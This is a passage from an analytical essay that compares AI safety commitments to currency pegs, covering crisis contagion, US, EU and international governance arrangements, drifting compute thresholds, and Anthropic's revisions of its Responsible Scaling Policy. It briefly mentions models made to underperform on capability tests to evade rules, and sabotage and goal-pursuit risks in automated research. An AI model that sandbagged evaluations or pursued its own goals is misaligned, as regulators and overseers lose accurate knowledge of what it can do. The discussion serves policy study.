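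The closest AI equivalent to the Bundesbank is a government that controls the supply of advanced chips. It could punish a developer indefinitely, but it might not be willing to. For example, it might have privately decided never to cut off chips to its own largest company. Parties to an agreement limiting AI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the conditions under which they would stop enforcing it.

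Schmidt also expected the countries that owed money to leave before Germany did. He pointed out that Italy, Britain and France had all left an earlier European arrangement, the "Snake", long before they had used up their credit. The developers to watch in a shared AI limit are likewise those that would give up the most to keep it, even if they still have plenty of money.

### How a crisis spreads

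When one country gives up its currency peg, others may find theirs harder to keep. Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz (1996), in *Contagious Currency Crises*, looked for this effect in quarterly data on 20 industrial countries from 1959 to 1993. They used much the same measure of attacks as in their search for warning signs, and compared 77 crises with 1,179 calm periods.

A crisis elsewhere raised a country's own risk of one by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for things like inflation, unemployment and budget deficits. That is a large increase, since crises occurred in only about 6 percent of the periods compared. The effect was almost three times as large in the years of the European exchange rate system.

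Two countries can also have crises together because the same thing hit both, such as a rise in German interest rates. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. When they allowed for differences between years, the effect fell to about 4 points and the evidence for it weakened. But real contagion also makes crises cluster in particular years, so this adjustment may have removed some of the effect they were trying to measure.

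Eichengreen and colleagues then compared two ways a crisis might spread. A devaluation makes a country's exports cheaper, which hurts the countries that compete with it. Finland's devaluation in 1992 seems to have hurt Sweden this way, because their exporters sold to the same foreign customers. Investors might also learn something from a devaluation about other countries in a similar position. If one government won't put up with high unemployment to save its peg, perhaps the others won't either. When the researchers tested both explanations together, trade links still predicted crises, but economic similarity did not.

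The finding about trade suggests that if an AI developer drops a shared limit, the pressure to do the same would be greatest on rivals that sell to the same customers. A company that makes a different product may feel little pressure, even if its safety policy is almost identical. The 8-point figure is not an estimate for AI companies.

When some countries abandon a currency peg, their departure can also help those that remain. In a model by Buiter and others that Eichengreen and colleagues describe, several countries peg their currencies to that of a central country, which has raised its interest rates. When the weakest countries leave and devalue, the central country's currency becomes more overvalued, so it lowers its rates, which eases the pressure on the countries still pegged to it. AI has no obvious counterpart, because a developer that abandons a shared limit and speeds up makes it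 harder for the others to keep to it.

### Five arrangements in late 2026

Responsibility for AI safety is now spread across state laws, proposals for industry bodies and international declarations. A promise is easier to rely on if somebody can detect and punish a breach, and if nobody powerful gains from its failure.

| Arrangement | Who can detect a breach | Who can punish it | Who gains if it fails |
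|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | State officials, with help from whistleblowers | State attorneys general | Developers that find the duties costly |
| Proposed standards body | Its testers, if developers let them in | Nobody, unless a law or contract gives it the power | Developers whose models would fail |
| Joint limit on the pace of AI | Evaluators inside each company | The other members, mainly by speeding up too | The first developer to break it |
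| Paris Call | Outside evaluators, if developers let them in | National authorities, under their own laws | Signatories that dislike outside testing |
| Possible agreement with China | Intelligence agencies, and inspectors if both sides agree | Other governments, for example through trade controls | A country that secretly goes ahead |

Of the five arrangements, only the state laws already specify penalties, and these laws mostly require developers to publish and follow a safety framework. None of the five yet gives anyone the power to enforce a limit on how fast AI advances.

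### Federal and state law

A federal law could remove the state duties all at once. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

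People who favour a federal override of state AI laws argue that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules, and that AI is a national matter. Those are reasonable arguments for a federal law with real duties, but a ban on state laws alone would put nothing in their place.

Even a good federal law would have a drawback if it replaced state laws, because a single repeal could then leave no law in place. Suppose California's and New York's laws each have a 10 percent chance of repeal in a given year, independently of each other. The chance of losing both is 1 percent. If Congress replaced them with one equally strict law that also had a 10 percent chance of repeal, the chance of being left with no law would be ten times as high. The federal law would have to be considerably stricter or better enforced to be worth that risk.

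The two states are not fully independent, because the same companies lobby both. Political support can also disappear within a state. Kraus notes that Colorado's governor signed a major AI law in 2024 but by 2025 supported a federal moratorium on such laws.

### An industry standards body

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. This private American organisation writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them, and a government agency supervises it.

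The power to expel matters because a broker generally can't deal with the public without belonging to the organisation. An AI developer could leave a voluntary standards body and keep selling its models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't by themselves change what companies do. She wants agreed measurements, a way to report failures to outsiders, and a duty to fix the problems testers find.

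Testers also need access to models, and a tester without legal powers cannot force a developer to grant it. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require developers to host outside evaluators. Huamani and Chan say that Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to do this voluntarily and to give the evaluators offices, badges and company laptops.

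Elon Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models, including those of three or four Chinese companies. Rivals would have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults. But they would also have an incentive to exaggerate them, and few companies will want to show a competitor their best unreleased work. Rivals would be more useful for proposing tests for a neutral body to run.

### Permission to agree on limits

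American competition law is an obstacle to any joint limit on the pace of AI, because an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel, even if they make it for safety. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company didn't intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

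Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, seeking triple damages and a court order against the slowdown. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements and argue that the companies made their agreement in the open. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

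Public statements can help rivals trust one another to keep a limit, but the plaintiffs are using such statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. The suit also exposes companies to damages for keeping a promise, whereas most penalties are for breaking one. A developer that saw a 10 percent chance of paying $1 billion in damages would have an expected loss of $100 million from keeping its commitment. The suit would also give a respectable excuse to a developer that wanted to leave anyway.

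A waiver would remove this problem, but it could also let a few dominant companies write the rules for AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made this objection in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* in September 2026. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he calls the group asking for a waiver a cartel.

He gives two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating agencies a special status, without publishing how anyone else could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and they gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were complex and dangerous, so manufacturers should control who sold and repaired them.

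Gomez has a commercial interest in this, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, but his examples are good evidence of what can go wrong when established companies decide who may enter a market or judge their products. They are weaker evidence against a limit on only the largest training runs, because it would hold back the leaders and give smaller companies time to catch up.

An antitrust waiver could let developers discuss dangerous capabilities and a maximum pace, but not prices, customers or the licensing of competitors. A government agency could supervise the talks and publish the results, and the waiver could expire after two years unless someone made the case for renewing it. The example of the rating agencies also suggests that developers shouldn't choose and pay their own testers. A levy on all developers could pay for testers whom the standards body assigns.

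### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies and notes that others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

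Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. SpaceXAI is not on the list of signatories either. Gomez's company signed, so he evidently objects to who makes the rules, not to joint commitments in general.

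The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, even during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All the signatories promised to work on a common framework for testing and a system for sharing warnings about serious incidents. The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the version on the Canadian site does not.

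The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. A developer could train the most dangerous model in the world without violating the declaration, as long as it disclosed the risks and could switch the model off. The signatories promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but those authorities would have to enforce them.

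The absence of some companies weakens this kind of declaration less than it would weaken a limit on the pace of development. If Anthropic warns other signatories about a new kind of attack, the warning is useful even if Google never joins. A company also gives up little of its lead by publishing test results. The same signatories would find it much harder to keep a promise to slow down while Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and every Chinese developer carried on.

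### China

In September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American companies of fearmongering, and White reports that China has no plans to slow down. But Chen Yixin, who heads China's security ministry, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. The two statements are compatible because a government may see AI as dangerous and still expect a slowdown to help its rivals.

China never joined the joint limit, so unlike a country that leaves a currency system, it has no promise to break. Its developers put pressure on the others just by continuing to work. This gives American companies a reason to leave the limit even if they fully trust one another.

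According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei has proposed starting with easier agreements. The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global body, would be harder. The hardest would limit how fast AI systems can develop improved versions of themselves.

That order makes sense given who gains from a breach. A country that lets its public models help terrorists make a virus gains almost nothing and might suffer from the virus too. It also can't easily hide a model that anyone can test. A country that secretly breaks the speed limit might gain a decisive military advantage, and the evidence would be inside its own data centres. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but satellites could often count missiles.

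### One rule or many

When enforcement is divided, a developer may train its models wherever the rules are loosest, and each authority may assume that another is watching. Companies also have to spend time on overlapping rules that don't make anyone safer. But putting one government in charge of all the rules would let it cancel them all.

Kraus gives evidence for both sides. After the Trump administration took office in 2025, the G7 countries issued a statement on AI that didn't contain the word "safety". The US and Britain both renamed their AI safety institutes, and the US government told its institute to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. American states kept passing AI laws, so they provided a real backup. But several international efforts that looked separate depended heavily on one government. The international changes also had other shared causes, since France had turned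 against strict rules for general-purpose AI in 2023, before Trump's election.

Whether many enforcers are better than one depends on what they enforce. If any of five authorities can make a developer publish its safety tests, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of doing its job, all five will fail only once in 100,000 cases. The extra authorities help even if their failures are far from independent. But a limit on the pace of development may break if even one important developer is outside it. I would therefore keep several authorities for reporting and testing, but try to get the leading developers under a single limit on pace if they are going to have one.

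### When a group promise is stronger

Developers that all slow down equally keep their relative positions, so sharing the sacrifice can make each of them much more likely to keep its promise. But if the commitment works only when every developer keeps it, that increase has to be large. Suppose a developer acting alone would have a 70 percent chance of keeping a limit for a year. For five developers to have the same chance of all keeping it, each must be 93 percent likely to do so.

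Members of a joint limit can also check one another. If each of four rivals has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing that the fifth has cheated, the chance that at least one notices is 76 percent. Rivals have a commercial reason to report cheating, unless they are cheating too. But noticing only helps if somebody then acts, and the easiest punishment is for everyone else to speed up, which ends the limit.

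A group promise is weaker when its members can share the blame for breaking it. The first company to abandon a limit may lose staff and customers, but later ones can say they had no choice. Each departure makes leaving less damaging for the next company and puts it at a greater disadvantage if it stays.

Developers can plan for this by agreeing beforehand on what happens if one of them leaves. If the limit can continue with any four of the five, each needs to be only about 78 percent reliable, instead of 93 percent, for the limit to be as reliable as the developer acting alone. The remaining four might loosen the limit by a small amount fixed in advance, so that they can tolerate staying in. This would work if the company that left was small or well behind, but if the leader left, the other four would probably follow.

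## Compute thresholds

Several governments can enforce a rule more consistently if they all check the same number, such as the amount of compute used to train a model.

### Counting operations

The A100, a chip that many developers used for AI training a few years ago, can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one A100 running at full speed would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 5,300 chips would take about ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

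Developers can also estimate the total compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Compute appeals to regulators because it lets them require precautions before a model exists. A cloud company renting out the chips can confirm how much compute was used without seeing the developer's code or data. A threshold also spares most small developers because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶. Most importantly, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

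The link between compute and danger is much weaker, because danger also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute only as an initial filter to identify which models need closer testing, not to determine which safeguards they need.

### The American and European thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it had to notify the government, report how they protected their models from theft, and share the results of safety tests. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler thought probably no existing model had crossed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same figure into state law.

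The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations covers more models. A developer that crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, for example because it has many users.

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but the EU kept the date for general-purpose models. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or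 €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The threshold figure has not kept up as well with the state of the art. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect that state, and an internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had urged one.

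### How a fixed number drifts

A fixed compute threshold serves its purpose less well as developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months. After t months, a model trained just below a fixed threshold X is as capable as one that would have needed

X × 2^(t/h)

when the threshold was set. A rule meant to cover every model at least as capable as the original X would now miss all those between X and this higher level. To go on covering them, the regulator would have to divide the threshold by 2^(t/h).

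Estimates of h vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 8.4 months, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. That guess includes the later stages of training and makes h about 3.6 months. The last column below covers the 28 months from August 2024, when the EU's Act entered into force, to December 2026.

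| Yearly fall in compute needed | h (months) | Drift after 12 months | Drift after 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (Epoch AI, low) | 12 | 2× | 5× |
| 2.7-fold (2012–2023 models) | 8.4 | 2.7× | 10× |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI, best guess) | 3.6 | 10× | 215× |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI, high) | 2.1 | 50× | 9,200× |

Based on Epoch AI's best guess, a model just under the EU's threshold today could match one that would have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in August 2024. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

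The drift may be slower than the table suggests, because some improvements help mainly in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may come from developers using more compute, which let them benefit from a few such improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability* reports that out of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could still drift considerably, because a run of that size is already large enough to benefit from many of these improvements. Epoch AI also notes that the underlying experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data is the more likely explanation for that improvement, and better data would also help models below the threshold.

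Regulators don't agree on which way to move a compute threshold. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). To keep pace with them, the EU's threshold would have had to rise from 10²⁵ to about 2.5 × 10²⁶ over those 28 months. To keep covering the same capabilities, it would have had to fall to about 5 × 10²². The Act's phrase about reflecting the state of the art supports raising the threshold, while concern about any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, supports lowering it.

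### Capability that the count misses

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later stages of training usually added about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later training of a smaller model. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The EU's AI Act avoids omitting later training by counting all the training that improves a model before release.

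Compute is harder to count when one model is distilled from another. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". The student needs only a fraction of the teacher's compute to learn much of what the teacher can do. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. If a teacher used 10²⁵ FLOP, a similar student would use only 3 × 10²³. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes adding the teacher's compute to the student's, which would put this student above the threshold. But a company that distils a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used.

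Training totals also leave out the compute a model uses when it answers questions. Reasoning models can solve harder problems if they run for longer, so users can raise a model's capability after the regulator has counted its training compute. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments might then have to monitor how people run models, which is much harder than monitoring training. A model that took 10,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. But if the dangerous uses need a lot of compute, they may be possible only in large data centres that regulators already watch.

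### Repeal, irrelevance and avoidance

Repeal is the easiest failure to notice because it is announced publicly and takes effect on a known date. It can also happen quickly, as it did with the American order, which lasted 15 months.

A threshold can also remain in force after it has lost its relevance. Nobody makes a quick profit by exposing an outdated threshold, as speculators can by ending an unsustainable currency peg, so it can last for years while more dangerous models fall below it. By August 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the state of the art with a model that used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold. The Commission could still classify such a model as risky, but it would have to justify the classification itself.

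Developers can also avoid a threshold that is still relevant. Cutting compute normally makes a model worse, which discourages large evasions, but a small cut makes little difference. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could stop just below 10²⁵ and make up the loss in about two weeks. One that planned to use 10²⁶ would need a year. An unusually large number of models just under the threshold would therefore suggest avoidance, though developers might choose similar amounts of compute for other reasons.

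A company can also build on somebody else's model. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). A company could therefore add 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP without crossing that threshold.

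### A threshold that crawls

Some governments have dealt with inflation by using a crawling peg, which moves the official exchange rate in small steps on a published schedule. Poland adopted one in October 1991 and at first devalued by 1.8 percent a month. Businesses could plan for the changes, and the government didn't have to defend a rate that inflation had made unrealistic. Poland still needed larger one-off devaluations in 1992 and 1993.

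A regulator could also lower a compute threshold on a schedule. If it divided the threshold by three every year, 10²⁵ would become about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the threshold would then be about 11 times too high to cover the original capabilities, compared with 100 times if it had stayed fixed. If efficiency only doubled each year, the threshold would be about 2.3 times too low, compared with 4 times too high if it had stayed fixed. Across Epoch AI's whole range of efficiency estimates, this crude schedule comes closer than a fixed threshold.

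The best argument against lowering the threshold on a schedule is that, as efficiency grows, society may also get better at defending itself, or tests may show that models of a certain size are harmless. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the growth in efficiency as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. A falling threshold also covers more small companies, since by their figures a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs less than $1 million.

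Regulators with full discretion could take all this into account, but they might also do nothing. Companies have a reason to lobby at every revision, and the EU's threshold stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission decides to change it. A threshold that changes gradually on a schedule keeps changing even if the regulator delays. A sensible compromise would be a slow automatic reduction that the regulator can stop or speed up if it publishes its reasons. Small companies that become covered as the threshold falls could be required only to report.

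### A revision rule in a draft treaty

The revision rule matters even more for an outright ban on large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four published treaty proposals with bans that start at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three years of tenfold yearly improvement would equal that gap.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of the four. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training above 10²² FLOP. Existing models could receive at most another 10²³ FLOP of training. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level they expect to be dangerous, which leaves a margin that drift uses up. If danger now began at 10²⁶ FLOP, the margin would be a hundredfold and would last h × log₂(100) months, or about two years when h is 3.6 months.

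Under the draft treaty, the head of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could block approval. This protects both countries from a reckless official, but the old threshold returns whenever they disagree. If the treaty's main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, emergency reductions should probably stand until both countries vote to reverse them.

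The ban alone would not stop the drift. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements in two leading models and found that researchers could have developed half of them with just eight advanced chips. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient, and such a restriction is far more intrusive than counting operations.

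### Triggers based on capability or company size

A rule that applied to any model with dangerous capabilities, however little compute was used to train it, would still cover those models as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues say that they would prefer such a rule, but that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing afterwards is too late to prevent a theft during training, and a developer that wants to avoid the rule can choose easy tests or make its model underperform. "Effective compute", which adjusts the training total for gains in efficiency, has similar problems, because there is no agreed way to measure it and regulators would need private information.

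Company size is much easier to check than training compute, and better algorithms don't change it. A size trigger would also prevent a large developer from escaping by training just below a compute threshold. But a new company can raise billions of dollars before it has any revenue, so spending on AI development would be a better measure than sales. Even a spending threshold would miss a small team that turned a public model into something dangerous.

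Compute and company size are therefore most useful for deciding who must report and run tests. Either one should be enough to trigger these duties, which would leave companies fewer ways to avoid them than requiring both, as California's law does for its main duties. The test results can then determine the safeguards.

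## Responsible scaling policies under competition

Test results can determine safeguards only if developers act on them even when doing so is expensive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first published framework of this kind from an AI company, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic dropped the RSP's implied promise to pause after 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026, without ever having announced a pause under it.

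### Small changes before a large one

In the first version of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic described the safeguards for its second and third safety levels in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. It promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one.

A year later, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of the policy in several minor ways, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. In the second version, of October 2024, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the old deadline had led to rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, and the company deserves credit for publishing its own lapses, but it still responded to a missed deadline by setting a later one.

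In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance. It recorded this in the policy's changelog, but its web page mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all its danger thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of releasing a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet.

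On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated its third-level safeguards, Anthropic also narrowed their security standard. The old standard required protection against insiders, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a foreign state. The new one excluded any insider who was sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was that many people would get help with weapons from an unguarded model, and that a trick for bypassing the filters was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible, although a thief could publish the stolen model. The timing makes it hard to know whether Anthropic changed the standard because it found the argument convincing or because the deadline was near.

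These edits drew complaints mostly from people who follow the company closely. They look like the gradual retreat a developer can make when each small change does it little harm.

### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026 Anthropic was getting close to one of its thresholds. Under version 2.2 of its policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make the case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February it decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold. It added that reaching the threshold was becoming harder to rule out, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

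Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. The removal was less serious than it looks, because Anthropic had already published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk that addressed some of the same concerns. But such a report was no longer required.

The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models too dangerous for the available safeguards | No training or deployment | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
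| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher levels | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | Only the higher one |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Public reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
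| Goals for safety work | No separate list | A public roadmap, which Anthropic does not treat as binding |
| Outside review of risk | Some expert input | Full review required, but only for extremely capable models and heavily redacted reports |

Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose when it had redacted something, but it also reduced the number of employees it promised to show the full reports to, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

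Anthropic has kept some of the new promises ahead of time. It aimed to develop a method that would find ways around its weapons filters better than the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them, and said it was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with five months of outside attempts. This supports the company's view that staff respond well to goals that are hard but possible, but it is little evidence of how the company would treat a goal that required it to stop training.

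### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company had also hoped that governments would step in by the time its models became dangerous, but federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.

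Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a higher threshold had been crossed, because crossing one could force a pause.

Later events give this argument some support. In November, less than nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic reported, based on its forecasts, that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner notes that a day earlier it had said its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. A company that had to pause once it met the threshold would have had a strong reason to wait for firmer evidence. However, Anthropic made the announcement in a filing to investors, who can sue a company for hiding important facts, so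 the new policy may not be why it disclosed this.

The threshold in the announcement is based on the highest research threshold in the old policy, at which people at the company expected to need protection against state-backed thieves. If Anthropic had kept that policy, it would probably have had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment before the end of 2026. Instead, it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

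### What the critics said

The angriest critics objected to what Anthropic's staff had told them. One critic wrote that he had asked employees about the complaint that Anthropic had broken an informal promise not to push AI capabilities forward. By his account, they answered that the scaling policy, unlike that vague promise, was an explicit commitment. He wrote that they assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold the company to it.

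Karnofsky replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both accounts can be true. The critic is recalling private conversations, which are hard to check, but Anthropic's own summary in May 2025 supports him, since it called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Someone who had read only that summary, or talked only to enthusiastic employees, would reasonably have thought the company was bound.

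GovAI's researchers disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They liked the risk reports, because no other leading developer explained in a structured way why it was going ahead with a model, and the inclusion of models that the public never sees. They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company attracts much less scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, when it publishes a report admitting high risk and carries on than when it breaks a promise to pause.

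Some critics were less worried than others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep its promise to pause. The promise's low credibility meant that the world lost less when Anthropic dropped it, but that doesn't help an employee who had believed the promise and joined because of it.

GovAI's most useful criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. Neither would reduce its lead much, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving them out. GovAI also thinks a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic did at the time.

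Relying on self-reporting has already caused problems. METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic's data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company wanted to keep it from helping other developers. Competition therefore limits what Anthropic will disclose to the public as well as what it will promise.

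European rules may restore a little of what the company dropped. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This requirement is much weaker than the old promise because developers largely set their own criteria, but a regulator can ask to see their reasoning.

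### Whether other developers followed

GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The review that Iowa Public Radio reported in July 2026 found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. That fits the prediction but doesn't show that Anthropic caused the retreat. The industry was already moving in this direction in early 2025, a year before Anthropic's version 3.0, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both made some safeguards depend on what their rivals did.

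OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's lead, adopting broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. It would be odd if they paid attention to Anthropic's policy only when it got stricter, so they may also follow when it weakens. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, and a proper test would compare dated versions of each company's policy from before and after February 2026.

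### Which explanation fits

A lack of means explains only part of the change, since Anthropic could have stopped training. The company also had plenty of money, at least by the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October. It had much less of a lead to spare, and Mowshowitz thinks it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI.

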